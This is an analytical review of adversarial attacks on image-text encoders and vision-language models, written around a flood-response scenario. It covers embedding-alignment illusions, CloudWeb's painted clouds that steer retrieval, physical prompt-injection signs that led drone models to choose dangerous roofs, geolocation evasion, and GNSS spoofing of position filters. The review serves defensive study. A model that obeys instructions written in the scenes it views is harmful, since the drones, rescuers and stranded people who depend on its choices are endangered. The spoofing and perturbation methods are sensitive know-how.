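Because of the weaker results on generated content, Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024) changed the target in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*. Their attack, CrossFire, uses an image generator to turn the attacker's text into a picture, then aligns the altered image with that picture's embedding. In ImageBind, a real photograph of a tiger had a similarity score of 0.29 with the text "A huge tiger" and 0.67 with a generated picture of one, so a generated picture is a much better guide to where images of tigers lie in the embedding space.

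At 16/255, CrossFire made the image generator draw the target in 98% of cases, against 51% for an illusion aimed at the text. For written output, the figures were 87% and 47%. The test was fairly easy, because nearly all of it used a single target, the tiger, and the classifier that judged the pictures had only ten labels, none of them another big cat. With "A dog is playing ball", which has two elements, CrossFire's success rate was 56% for pictures and only 14% for text. An attacker who wants a satellite tile to mean "flooded road beside an intact bridge" might well have the same trouble.

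Zhang, Zhang and colleagues later ran CrossFire on tasks that compare images with text. It succeeded in 35% of classification tests and in none of the search tests, where a text query had to return the altered image as the top result. The worked example suggests why. CrossFire would move the dry field towards the genuine flooded picture at (0.30, 0.10, 0.95), and even a perfect copy of that embedding would score only 0.30 with the words "flooded field". The fake would then only tie with the real pictures, whereas moving it towards the text embedding lets it outscore them.

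Attacks aimed at text are sensitive to wording. An illusion built for "A photo of an elephant" ranked first for that query but much lower for "A walking elephant". In the same comparison, when the attacker did not know the exact wording, ordinary illusions succeeded in 93% of classification tests but only 46% of searches. On a collection of freely written captions, which vary more in wording than class labels and more closely resemble field reports, they succeeded 10% to 29% of the time, depending on the encoder.

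An attacker can get round some of this by aligning the image with the average of many phrasings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did so and raised the average success in search to 78%. They also added such images to a text-searchable archive. When altered images made up 1% of the collection, the share of queries for which ImageBind ranked the right picture first fell from 41% to 20%. With LanguageBind, another encoder, it fell from 40% to 12%, but with a third, One-PEACE, it fell by only about five percentage points. A few altered tiles in a satellite archive could likewise spoil searches by people looking for something else.

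The attack is harder to run through text because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by a fraction of a per cent. When the same team altered up to a tenth of a text's words and left the images alone, ordinary illusions succeeded in 26% of classification tests and 11% of searches. This is somewhat reassuring for systems that accept field reports from the public, though people can still submit false reports.

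### The modality gap

CrossFire succeeds with generators and fails with text searches because of the modality gap, the separation between image and text embeddings. *Mind the Gap* (2022), which named the gap, found that it exists before training starts. An encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders produce different cones. The cones remain separate after contrastive training.

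Contrastive training leaves image and text embeddings in separate groups because moving the groups closer together can increase the loss. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes an experiment that showed this increase. At the low temperatures that trainers normally use, training seems to settle with the gap in place. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) shows the same separation in two versions of CLIP and in a model called FLAVA, with matched images and captions far apart in each.

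In the worked example, the third number represents the gap. It is 0.95 for both genuine images and 0 for both texts. Suppose the attacker raises the score from 0.50 to 0.90. In an embedding of length 1, a first number of 0.90 leaves at most 0.44 for the third. The altered image would then match "flooded field" very closely, but any program that uses the third number could detect that it is unlike any image from a camera.

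### Where closer alignment stops helping

Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, tested whether this matters. They took the average of many image embeddings and the average of many text embeddings, and called the direction from the first average to the second the *modality axis*. If *a* is an arrow of length 1 along that axis, their attack solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\big\langle t-f(x+\delta),\,a\big\rangle$$

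The first term pulls the image towards the target text, as before. The angle brackets in the second term measure how far apart the text and the image lie along the axis, so this term rewards an embedding that stays on the image side. The weight *λ* sets the balance between the two terms, and with *λ* = 0 the attack is an ordinary illusion. Sawai and Zhou set *λ* to 0.5 for their CLIP model, and the altered images then lay as far along the axis on average as clean ones.

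Sawai and Zhou attacked 350 photographs, with a target drawn at random from nearly 1,000 classes and a large budget of 32/255. Classification failed every time. To test captioning, they passed the embeddings to ClipCap, which uses a small network to turn an image embedding into a prompt for the language model GPT-2. On the version of ClipCap trained on the COCO collection, GapAttack succeeded in 57.4% of cases, and the attack without the second term succeeded in 44.0%. On a version trained on other captions, the figures were 64.9% and 55.7%.

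These numbers are favourable to the attacker, because Sawai and Zhou report each attack at whichever degree of alignment turned out best and count a caption as a success if the target is among the ten classes closest to it. Unaltered images passed that test about 2% of the time. Some of the failures, though, are probably due more to the captioning program than to any resistance to the attack. The 1,000 classes include over a hundred breeds of dog, and a program that learned from everyday captions will tend to write "dog" rather than the breed.

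The two tasks differ because they use the embedding differently. A classifier ranks labels by their scores. In the worked example, both texts have zero in the third position, so changing the embedding's third number cannot change which text ranks first. The modality gap therefore does not affect the ranking, and the attack succeeds once the false label has the higher score. A captioning model passes every number through a network trained on real examples, so an unusual embedding can produce odd text even when its score with the target is high.

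The caption writer's training on image embeddings doesn't fully explain why it is easier to mislead from the image side of the gap. If it did, a caption writer trained on *text* embeddings should be easier to mislead from the text side. Sawai and Zhou tested this and found that embeddings on the image side still worked better, succeeding in 72.0% of cases compared with 57.4% for the text side. For the COCO version of ClipCap, the figures were 57.4% and 36.0%. Position along the axis clearly matters, since replacing the axis with a random direction made the attack worse than leaving out the second term. It is still unclear why the image side works better even for the text-trained program.

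Further tests with ImageBind and 100 photographs tracked the ordinary attack, without the second term, as it brought the images closer to their target texts. Here "search" means using the altered image as a query and checking whether the first result belongs to the target class.

| Cosine with the target text | Captioning | Image generation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 24% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 57% | 43% |
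| 0.5 | 44% | 69% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 81% | 62% |

At an alignment of 0.5, the attack already made classification fail for every image. Closer alignment at first made the attack more effective on the other three tasks. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 made it much more effective in search but barely more effective in image generation. In captioning, its success rate fell from 48% to 45%, a difference of only three images that could be chance. The gap between tasks is too large to be chance, since at 0.7 the same kind of altered image misled the image generator 81% of the time and the caption writer 45% of the time.

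At 0.7, GapAttack raised the attack success rate to 56% for captioning and 90% for image generation, but lowered it to 53% for search. In a seminar abstract published by UMass (2025), Tingwei Zhang, the founding study's first author, wrote that illusions "compromise any downstream tasks". That is a fair description of the range of tasks they can affect, but their success rate has to be measured for each task, and a perfect score against a classifier does not reliably predict the others.

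### What carries over to overhead images

All of these tests used everyday photographs, sounds or street scenes. The closest geospatial evidence comes from *GeoThreat*, in which Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) attacked chat models that describe overhead images. Part of their objective is the same expression, 1 minus the cosine, but the target is a second overhead image instead of a text. They computed the changes on five public CLIP encoders, without access to the chat models. At 16/255, GeoChat and TeoChat, two models made for remote sensing, gave descriptions that matched the target image in 71% to 75% of cases.

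Aligning whole-image embeddings by cosine similarity accounted for most of the attack's success. Against TeoChat, this alone succeeded in 67% of cases, and in 71% when Fu and colleagues also aligned small patches of the image. Against LLaVA, a general chat model, adding the patches raised success from 62% to 73%. Such models take in features from many parts of an image, so the overall embedding does not alone determine what they write. Fu and colleagues also tested classification, but on different images, so their results do not show how one altered satellite image would affect several tasks at once.

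For the flood agency, the attack would most likely produce inconsistent outputs. An attacker with the encoder's weights could almost certainly get a dry tile labelled as flooded. The system might then match reports of flooding to that tile, depending on how closely the crews' wording resembled the attacker's. A caption written from the same embedding could still describe a dry field. If the ranking depends on the label, this may be enough for an attacker who only wants boats sent to the wrong place. It would be much less effective if the duty officer reads the caption before sending them.

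## From an altered satellite image to a false written answer

A duty officer might catch a false label by reading the caption. That check is weaker if the system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because an altered image can also change which documents the system finds. In *RS-RAG*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system for overhead images because existing vision-language models tended to describe scenes generically and could not draw on outside knowledge.

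A typical system of this kind answers a question about an image in four steps.

1. An image encoder turns the image into an embedding.
2. A retriever keeps the few stored texts whose embeddings are most similar to it.
3. The system puts those texts into a prompt, together with the image and the question.
4. A vision-language model writes the answer.

The system uses the image twice, in steps 1 and 3. If someone has altered the image, the false answer may come from the retrieved texts, from the model's processing of the image, or from both.

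### The design of CloudWeb

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) followed one error through all four steps in *From Clouds to Hallucinations*. Their attack, CloudWeb, adds cloud-like patterns to the image so that the search returns texts about weather. The attacker needs a copy of the retriever's encoders, or of similar ones, to compute the patterns, but does not alter the stored texts, the retriever or the vision-language model.

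The attacks in the previous section adjusted every pixel separately. CloudWeb adjusts only five numbers, which set the severity of the weather, the opacity of the clouds, the strength of the haze, the softness of the edges and the random texture. It then computes each new pixel as a blend:

$$x' = (1-A)\,H(x) + A\,C$$

Here *H*(*x*) is the original pixel under a thin haze, *C* is the colour of the cloud, and *A* is the cloud's opacity at that point. Where *A* is 0.6, the new value is 60% cloud colour.

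For each image, a search program tries about 90 settings and keeps the best, which takes roughly 43 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Its objective resembles the alignment objective in the previous section. It rewards similarity to weather texts, penalises similarity to texts that fit the original scene, and adds a penalty unless a weather text outranks a scene text by at least a small margin. Two more terms keep the clouds smooth and their coverage near 18% of the image.

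These clouds are plainly visible. Han and colleagues showed one altered image to 30 people, and 21 thought the clouds looked artificial. An officer in a hurry might still accept them as genuine, since satellite images are often cloudy.

The test used 700 queries, 100 from each of seven datasets. The queries covered scene recognition, captioning, descriptions of change between two images, and questions about aerial photographs taken after a flood. Han and colleagues ran them through five retrievers from the CLIP family, two of which, GeoRSCLIP and RemoteCLIP, were made for remote sensing.

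### Which texts the search returned

The table gives the percentage of queries with at least one weather text among the top five results.

| Retriever | Original image | Blurred image | Random clouds | CloudWeb computed on this retriever | CloudWeb computed on GeoRSCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRSCLIP | 0.71 | 0.86 | 5.57 | 43.29 | 43.29 |
| RemoteCLIP | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.14 | 8.57 | 18.14 |
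| CLIP, smaller version | 0.86 | 0.57 | 4.29 | 12.86 | 23.29 |
| CLIP, larger version | 0.86 | 0.57 | 15.29 | 39.29 | 32.86 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.43 | 1.57 | 3.57 | 19.86 | 26.86 |

On GeoRSCLIP, the attack raised the figure from 0.71% to 43.29%. Clouds drawn by the same program with fixed settings raised it to only 16.43%, so much of the effect came from fitting the clouds to each image.

RemoteCLIP's much lower figure of 8.57% is a poor guide to how much it can withstand, because the search must have missed better cloud patterns. The last column shows that clouds computed on GeoRSCLIP brought up weather texts for 18.14% of queries when tried on RemoteCLIP, more than twice as many as clouds computed on RemoteCLIP itself. Transferred clouds also did better on the smaller CLIP and OpenCLIP. An attacker with full access to a retriever can always borrow a pattern from another one, so a thorough search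 should never do worse than the borrowed pattern. Han and colleagues say that transfer between retrievers weakens the attack, but in their figures this holds only for the larger CLIP.

The attack also worked better when the collection of stored texts was larger. In a rerun on GeoRSCLIP, the same altered images brought up weather texts for 19% of queries when the collection held 10,000 texts, and for 41% with the full collection. On RemoteCLIP, the figure rose from 0.4% to 8.4%. A larger collection contains more weather texts that an altered image could match. Many of the stored texts in this test were captions of other places, and some described what a cloudy scene looks like. An agency that first narrows its search to documents about the right district and week would probably have fewer such texts for the image to match, though nobody has tested this.

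Results varied widely between datasets. With GeoRSCLIP, the attack worked on 83 of 100 queries from a set of questions about low-resolution satellite images, but on only 28 of 100 from FloodNet, the set of post-flood photographs. Success also depended on the subject of the texts. When Han and colleagues targeted one kind of weather at a time, texts about clouds reached the top five for 19% of queries, texts about smoke or mist for 7%, and texts about fog or haze for 2%. The attack seems to retrieve texts that describe what the added pattern looks like, which makes it much less flexible than a pixel perturbation, whose target can be any sentence. None of these tests shows that painted clouds could retrieve a report that a flooded road is dry.

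### Why blur disturbed the search without steering it

Blurring the image changed the top five results for more than 99% of queries on every retriever, but it brought up weather texts for at most 1.57% of queries.

The first of these measures counts any difference in the list, and even very small shifts can change the list. Caption collections are full of near-duplicates. For one picture of a baseball field, the top three results all described a yellow field on grass and differed slightly in wording and punctuation. Such similar captions have almost equal scores, so they change places easily.

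Suppose seven baseball captions score between 0.304 and 0.310, spaced 0.001 apart, and the best cloud text scores 0.260. A blur that moves each score up or down by as much as 0.003 may well push the sixth caption into the top five, but the list would still be about baseball. The cloud text needs to gain nearly 0.05 on the baseball captions to enter the top five. On GeoRSCLIP, CloudWeb raised the similarity with the target weather text by 0.042 on average and lowered the similarity with the scene text by 0.019. In the example, those changes would put the cloud text at 0.302 and the best baseball caption at 0.291.

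To gain that much, the change has to push in the right direction. For a small change *δ* to the image, the change in a text's score *s* is roughly

$$\Delta s \approx \sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the sum, over all pixel values, of the change in each value times the score's sensitivity to that value. Han and colleagues argue that fine-grained noise raises some values and lowers others, so its contributions to the score of a weather text mostly cancel out. A cloud brightens a broad area, as real clouds do in captioned photographs, and its contributions add up. The argument about noise probably also applies to blur, since blur mostly alters fine detail around edges.

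An attack can still do harm when it changes the output in a way the attacker didn't intend. In one FloodNet example, the query was whether the area was flooded. The top result for the original image described two cars in a river, while the top result for the CloudWeb version described sunlight on potholes in the water. Han and colleagues list this among the attack's failures because no weather text appeared, but a flood agency would probably care more that the top result no longer mentioned the cars.

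### From retrieved texts to answers

For the answer stage, Han and colleagues used only the 303 queries for which the attack had put a weather text into GeoRSCLIP's top five. They gave six vision-language models the altered image, the question and the top three texts. They counted the answers that introduced weather that was absent from the answers for the original image and texts.

The effect was largest in Qwen2.5-VL. GeoChat and H2RSVLM, which were made for remote sensing, also gave far more weather answers under CloudWeb than under blur or random clouds. The table shows the other four models. Its last column estimates how often the whole attack would work, from the altered image to the answer, by multiplying each rate by 303/700.

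| Model | New weather answers, of 303 | Rate among the 303 | Estimated rate among all 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 172 | 56.8% | 24.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 121 | 39.9% | 17.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 107 | 35.3% | 15.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86 | 28.4% | 12.3% |

The estimate is almost certainly too low, because it assumes that the other 397 queries would produce no new weather answers, even though their images also have clouds painted on them. If those queries produced weather answers as often as random clouds did in the same test, the estimate would rise from 17% to 21% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 15% to 24% for InstructBLIP.

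The choice of retriever, by contrast, raises the estimate, because GeoRSCLIP was the easiest of the five to steer. The estimate for Qwen2.5-VL would fall from about 25% to 5% if the retriever were steered at the 8.57% rate measured on RemoteCLIP and Qwen2.5-VL still followed the weather texts 57% of the time. All six models date from between 2023 and early 2025, so their rates may be a poor guide to systems built on current models.

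### The visible clouds as a rival explanation

A model that writes "farmland with clouds" for a picture with clouds painted on it has described the picture correctly. Han and colleagues used another language model to judge the answers and instructed it to count any weather content that the original texts and answer did not support as a hallucination. Because the judge did not receive the images, it could not distinguish a false report of clouds from an accurate one.

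Another problem is that Han and colleagues chose the 303 queries because a weather text appeared in the top five results, but they put only the top three results into the prompt. A weather text ranked first for 204 queries and between second and fifth for the other 99, so the model may not have received one for some of those 99.

The random clouds offer a rough control. With them, the system seldom retrieved weather texts, so most prompts paired a cloudy picture with texts about something else. On the same 303 queries, they led to 12 new weather answers from LLaVA-1.5, 18 from LLaVA-1.6 and 44 from InstructBLIP, compared with 86, 121 and 107 under CloudWeb. This suggests that the weather texts account for much of CloudWeb's effect. However, the random clouds may have looked less like clouds than CloudWeb's did. The fixed-setting clouds would have made a fairer comparison because the same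 program drew them, but Han and colleagues report no answers for them.

Some answers contain better evidence that the retrieved texts shaped them. When Qwen2.5-VL was asked where an intersection was, its answer mentioned the soft texture of the cloud cover and said it did not match a runway, building blocks or a water body. One of the stored texts describes clouds by their soft texture and names the same three things in the same order. The model could hardly have got that list from a picture of a road junction. In another case, answers from four of the six models described a pond in a picture of farmland, though none had mentioned one for the original image. The retrieved texts clearly shaped some answers, but there are too few published examples to tell how many.

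Research on general image-text models suggests a possible reason. *When RAG Hurts* reports that relevant retrieved text can make a model pay less attention to the image overall and shift its attention away from the parts that matter for the question. The paper studied useful texts, including some that contained the right answer, so applying its finding to false texts is an inference.

Two more runs would largely settle how much of the effect passed through the search, one with the altered image and the original texts, and one with the original image and the altered texts. Han and colleagues report neither, so the estimates of 12% to 25% describe only the attack as a whole. The split matters to an agency because a more robust search engine will not help much if most of the effect comes through the picture.

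### A thermal pattern on infrared images

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AirflowAttack*, left out the search step and attacked infrared images, which record heat. They computed a single smooth pattern, shaped like swirls of warm and cool air, and added it to every image. They built the pattern using one CLIP model tuned to infrared images, then tested it unchanged on four other CLIP models and six vision-language models. They took the test images from five public collections, keeping only those whose file names or metadata marked them as infrared.

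The perturbation budget was 100/255, more than twelve times the common 8/255. The pattern comes near that limit only in places, and where Su and colleagues measured the average change, it was under 2% of the brightness range. The pattern changed the predicted scene for 48.5% of 9,720 images, averaged over the five CLIP models. Four simpler disturbances with the same limit, such as stripes and blocks of hot and cold, changed it for 27.7% to 37.0%. In a smaller test with a budget of 20/255, AirflowAttack changed the prediction for only 13%.

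These figures count any change of label, even from a wrong one to the right one, so they are closer to CloudWeb's count of altered result lists than to its count of weather texts. RemoteCLIP, which CloudWeb rarely steered, changed its label for 50.6% of the infrared images, so an encoder may be easy to disturb even when it is hard to steer towards a particular meaning.

AirflowAttack had a clear advantage over the simpler disturbances against CLIP models, but mostly lost it when vision-language models had to answer questions. On 1,000 images, it cut Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at naming the scene from 35.2% to 21.8%, while the four simpler disturbances cut it to between 20.9% and 22.0%. For three of the six vision-language models, at least one simpler disturbance did more damage than AirflowAttack. AirflowAttack did alter the images much less on average. A defender who measured only the label changes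 would have overestimated the attack's effect on written answers.

Su and colleagues also asked the models to point out signs of heat in the images. Qwen2.5-VL's score rose under attack, from 86.6% to 94.4%. The researchers think the model mistook the attack pattern for real evidence of heat, such as temperature gradients. But simpler disturbances, including stripes that do not look much like moving air, raised the score almost as much, to about 94%, so the rise may instead be a general reaction to disturbed images or a quirk of how the task was scored.

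All of this took place on image files. Su and colleagues leave open whether heat sources on the ground could produce such a pattern.

### Words in the scene

An attacker can also write instructions where a camera will see them, such as on a roof. A vision-language model processes this text along with the user's prompt and has no reliable way to distinguish the two. Placing instructions in material that a model is only supposed to read is called *prompt injection*.

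In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs on two drone tasks, using rendered images and two general models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5. In the first task, the model had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, and the attacker put a sign on the dangerous one. In the second, it had to find a particular police car, and the attacker put words on a different car. The researchers had no access to the models' weights, so they searched for effective wording and colours by submitting images and reading the replies.

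They then tested the signs on images not used in the search. GPT-4o chose the dangerous roof in 71% of cases with the sign and in none without it. InternVL2.5 chose it in 52% of cases with the sign and 22% without. In the police car task, GPT-4o picked the wrong car in 91% of cases with the words and in none without them, while InternVL2.5 did so in 67% with the words and 15% without. In a simulated flight, where the view changed as the drone approached, the drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the dangerous one in 92% of runs with the sign.

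The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, attacks using a poorly chosen phrase succeeded 6% of the time, even in optimised colours. Better phrases in plain colours raised the success rate to 26%, and optimising both raised it to 73%.

The attack sometimes worked even when the model identified the danger. In a test with a small ground robot and printed signs, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk that driving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to drive on.

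Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the prompt the system uses. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. Their attacker does not know the user's question, cannot query the deployed system, and chooses the text in advance. Across ten models, the attack succeeded in 70% to 98% of cases in two simulators, one of which simulated a city. It also succeeded more than 80% of the time on a real ground vehicle with a camera, despite changes in distance and lighting, but neither team flew a real drone.

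Text is harder to put in a satellite image because letters, like patches, must be large enough to span several pixels. If a legible letter needs to be about seven pixels tall, it would have to measure 70 metres in 10-metre imagery and about two metres in 30-centimetre imagery, which fits on a large roof. An attacker could more easily reach the flood system through a photograph attached to a field report.

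The words can be a false label rather than an order, as in the police car task. A sign with the wrong village's name in a photograph could mislead the agency's summary in the same way. If the model ignored all lettering, it would avoid this risk but miss the calls for help that people stranded by floods paint on their roofs.

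## Attacks that reach or start from location data

A sign with the wrong village's name can cause errors in a written summary, and it can also mislead a program that estimates a photograph's location from what it shows. The flood agency might need such a program because many websites strip the coordinates from a picture before passing it on. An attacker could alter the picture so that the program returns false coordinates, or leave the picture alone and supply false coordinates with it.

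### From an altered photograph to false coordinates

Most of the evidence on altered pictures comes from privacy research on how to stop strangers from working out where someone lives. The same methods would work against the agency, so the measurements are useful to both sides.

GeoCLIP matches photographs to stored coordinates. In the supplement to their 2023 paper, Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues pointed out that anyone can download the CLIP encoder inside the model and could use it to add noise that steers a photograph towards the text "Eiffel Tower". GeoCLIP would then match the photograph with the wrong coordinates. The researchers proposed this as a privacy defence but did not measure its effect. The modality gap might weaken the attack, because the layers that GeoCLIP adds on top of CLIP learned only from images.

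Niccoli, Becattini and Seidenari (2026), in *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips*, aimed at the coordinates directly. With full access to GeoCLIP's weights, they gave each photograph a random false location more than 2,500 km away and looked for the pixel change that makes this loss as small as possible:

$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_T)}{\sum_i \exp(s_i)}$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the photograph's similarity to the *i*-th set of stored coordinates, and *s<sub>T</sub>* is its similarity to the false set. This is essentially the contrastive training loss with the false coordinates replacing the true ones, except that the attack adjusts the photograph instead of the encoder.

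On about 3,000 photographs, ordinary projected gradient descent put 72% of the answers within 1 km of the false location with a budget of 2/255, and 97% with a budget of 4/255. GeoCLIP places only 14% of unaltered photographs within 1 km of their true location. That comparison is a little unfair, because the false location always comes from the stored coordinates, while the true one may have no stored entry nearby. But even when Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues used the test photographs' own coordinates as the candidate locations, GeoCLIP got within 1 km for only 30% of the photographs. As with images and texts, an attacker can make a false pair match better than most genuine pairs.

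Niccoli and colleagues' own method, the RoadTrip Attack, raised the figure at 2/255 to 93% by using temporary targets. It picks several inside a circle around the false location, moves the picture a few steps towards each, and keeps the four results that land closest. It then repeats this, shrinking the circle as the answers get nearer. Spacing the temporary targets evenly between the true and false locations made the attack much less effective (32%), probably because a straight line on the map is not straight in the embedding space. RoadTrip's changes were somewhat more visible than those of the ordinary attack at the same budget.

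Niccoli and colleagues also tested pictures altered for GeoCLIP on Img2Loc and G3, two RAG systems that look up similar photographs with known locations. At a budget of 2/255, Img2Loc placed 7.6% of the altered pictures within 25 km of the true location, and G3 placed 3.0%. The researchers give no figures for unaltered pictures, but a weaker attack at the same budget left the two systems at 24% and 33%, so the normal rates are presumably at least that high. They also didn't report how often the answers landed near the false location, so although the attack clearly made both systems less accurate, it may not have steered them toward any particular place.

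That weaker attack, *GeoShield*, targets commercial models whose weights are secret. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o describe each picture without any clue to its location. They subtracted the description's embedding from the picture's, treated the remainder as the geographical part, and pushed the picture away from it. The remainder must also contain the modality gap, so the attack may disturb more than geography. Still, the step makes the attack stronger, since GPT-4o's average error fell from 7,564 km to 4,481 km without it.

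Liu and colleagues computed GeoShield's image changes on three public CLIP models with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On 1,602 street-level pictures, GeoShield cut the share that GPT-4o placed within 2,500 km of the true location from 91% to 34%, while random noise left it unchanged. For Gemini 2.5, the share fell much less, from 94% to 81%.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) observed in *GeoCloak* that small details often reveal where a picture was taken, such as a small sign in Khmer script that places it in Cambodia. Their program therefore finds and edits these details, for instance by rewriting a shop sign or swapping a traffic sign for one from a neighbouring country. It can also add pixel noise to hide the remaining clues, and it is designed to continue until its own model can no longer identify the country. The median cost per picture was 32 cents, and the median time was about eight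 minutes.

GeoCloak has no fixed perturbation budget, so its results are not directly comparable with the others. On the same pictures, though, attackers identified the correct city 9.9% of the time with GeoCloak and 19.7% with GeoShield. GeoCloak also changed the pictures' CLIP embeddings much less, with an average cosine similarity between the original and altered versions of 0.92, compared with 0.42 for GeoShield. Its edits would therefore probably be harder to detect with a screening tool that looks for unusual embeddings.

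| Study | Pixel budget | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niccoli and colleagues | 2/255 | GeoCLIP, with full access | Within 25 km | 34.5% | 0.03% |
| Liu and colleagues | 8/255 | GPT-4o | Within 25 km | 17.7% | 2.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 8/255 | GPT-4.1 | Within 25 km | 23.2% | 3.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | 8/255 | Claude 3.5 | Within 25 km | 9.0% | 1.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 8/255 | Gemini 2.5 | Within 25 km | 21.9% | 13.0% |
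| Wu and colleagues | None fixed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct city | 51.3% | 13.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | None fixed | GeoCLIP | Correct city | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | None fixed | Average of 11 set-ups | Correct city | 41.2% | 9.9% |

Any wrong location is enough to hide a home address, but someone who wants boats sent to a particular empty village has to make the model guess that village. Of these three studies, only the RoadTrip tests measured success at producing a chosen location, and only with access to GeoCLIP's weights. None of the studies used satellite images, which normally come with coordinates calculated from the satellite's orbit. The agency therefore has no reason to guess the location of satellite images from the picture, but it is exposed to these attacks through photographs from residents.

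### False place names on signs

An attacker can steer a location estimate by changing the words in the scene, without computing anything. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to make four altered versions of each of 5,111 photographs. One version had its main signs blanked out. The other three had new text: one with text that suited the place, one with unrelated text, and one with text that named somewhere on another continent. The team asked 20 vision-language models to give coordinates without any written reasoning.

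With the false place names, the median error rose from 282 km to 1,347 km. Depending on the model, 6.5% to 20.1% of the answers fell within 50 km of the place named on the sign. These percentages cover only the third of the photographs for which a map search could find that place.

Much of the added error occurred even when the signs did not name a place. Compared with blank signs, false place names raised the average error by 1,577 km, and unrelated words raised it by 959 km. But the unrelated words were usually in a different script, which is itself a clue to location.

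Li and colleagues also tested two models with a prompt warning about conflicts between text and scenery. The prompt raised the share of conflicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash detected from 14% to 49%, but lowered GPT-4o mini's share from 33% to 19%. Neither model improved at both detecting conflicts and locating the picture. A sign naming the next village would probably be harder to catch than one naming another continent, because the buildings and vegetation would fit that village too.

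### How a position filter weighs its sources

False coordinates can also come from the positioning system itself. Suppose the agency flies a drone that gets one position from satellite navigation (GNSS) and another from a camera that compares the ground with a stored map. A *position filter* combines the two. It gives each source a weight that depends on its *variance*, the square of its typical error, so that the less certain source counts for less:

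$$\hat{x}=\frac{x_g/\sigma_g^2+x_v/\sigma_v^2}{1/\sigma_g^2+1/\sigma_v^2}$$

Here *x<sub>g</sub>* and *x<sub>v</sub>* are the positions from GNSS and the camera, and the *σ*² terms are their variances. Suppose the drone's true position is 0 and the camera reports it correctly, but a spoofer shifts the GNSS reading by 4 m. If both variances are 1, each source has half the weight and the result moves 2 m. If the drone then flies over floodwater, where the camera finds few landmarks and its variance rises to 9, GNSS has nine tenths of the weight and the result moves 3.6 m.

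Many filters reject a reading that disagrees too strongly with the rest. A *three-sigma check* allows a difference of up to three times the typical disagreement, which is the square root of the two variances added together. The limit is 4.2 m over land and 9.5 m over water, so the false reading passes both times. The largest error that can pass moves the result by

$$\frac{3\,\sigma_v^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_v^2}}$$

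This comes to 2.1 m over land and 8.5 m over water. An uncertain camera estimate gives the false reading more weight and loosens the check that should catch it. A strong, clean counterfeit signal may also help the attacker by leading the GNSS receiver to report a low variance.

A real filter repeats this calculation many times a second, starting each time from its previous estimate. Once a small error enters that estimate, the next false reading can be slightly larger without standing out.

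*Drift with Devil* (2020), presented at the USENIX Security conference, exploited this kind of weakness in self-driving cars. The researchers found periods when a spoofed GPS position could take over the car's combined position estimate, even though carmakers had reason to hope that combining GPS with other sensors would prevent this. They designed an attack called FusionRipper that waits for such a period. Using recordings of real drives, they reported success rates of over 97% at pushing the car off the road and 91.3% at moving it into oncoming traffic. These figures apply to the systems of that time.

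The same paper proposed a defence in which a camera watches the lane markings, so the car can detect that it is drifting out of its lane even if its estimated position is wrong. A drone over a flood could not use this defence because it has no lane markings to follow.

*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) tests a later approach, which uses a vision-language model to detect conflicts between the camera view and the reported route. The researchers changed only the coordinates. In some cases the false route turns left while the car turns right, and in others the reported position freezes while the car drives on. The researchers fitted the false routes to real roads, so checking them against a map alone would not expose them. A drift of a metre or two would probably be much harder to catch this way, because the view hardly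 changes.

For flood mapping, 3.6 m is less than half the width of a 10 m pixel, but it could matter a great deal to a landing drone. Editing a photo's geotag can move a report by many kilometres, and no position filter will check the edit.

### When the claimed location contradicts the picture

Editing a geotag doesn't alter the photograph, so the agency could ask a vision-language model whether the picture fits the claimed place. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this by showing five models a street photograph, naming a place and asking whether the camera had been within 150 m of it. The false claims named real places between 150 m and 6 km away.

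The models accepted 70% of the true claims and 38% of the false ones. They were using the photographs, because they accepted only 5% of the claims when Zhang and Wang swapped in photographs from another continent, and none with a blank grey picture. The models accepted false claims more often when the named place was nearby. The published scores imply that they accepted about 58% of false claims when the place was 150 to 300 m away and about 25% when it was 3 to 6 km away.

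The models also differed in how often they accepted claims. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 93.5% of true claims and 35.1% of false ones, while Claude Opus 5 accepted 47.2% and 13.1%. If the agency received 1,000 reports, 50 of them with a false location, Gemini would let through about 18 false reports and reject about 60 genuine ones at those rates. Claude would let through only about 7 false reports but reject some 500 genuine ones, which is hardly acceptable during a rescue.

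Confidence scores would not help much. Across the five models, 84% of the wrongly accepted claims came with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, at 10%.

In a separate task, Zhang and Wang told the models that the photographer was near a landmark and asked for the exact location. This hint was always true but imprecise. For streets that the models could rarely locate without the hint, the typical answer was as far from the true spot as the landmark was, as if the model had repeated the landmark's location. For more recognisable streets, the answers were usually closer to the true spot than the landmark was.

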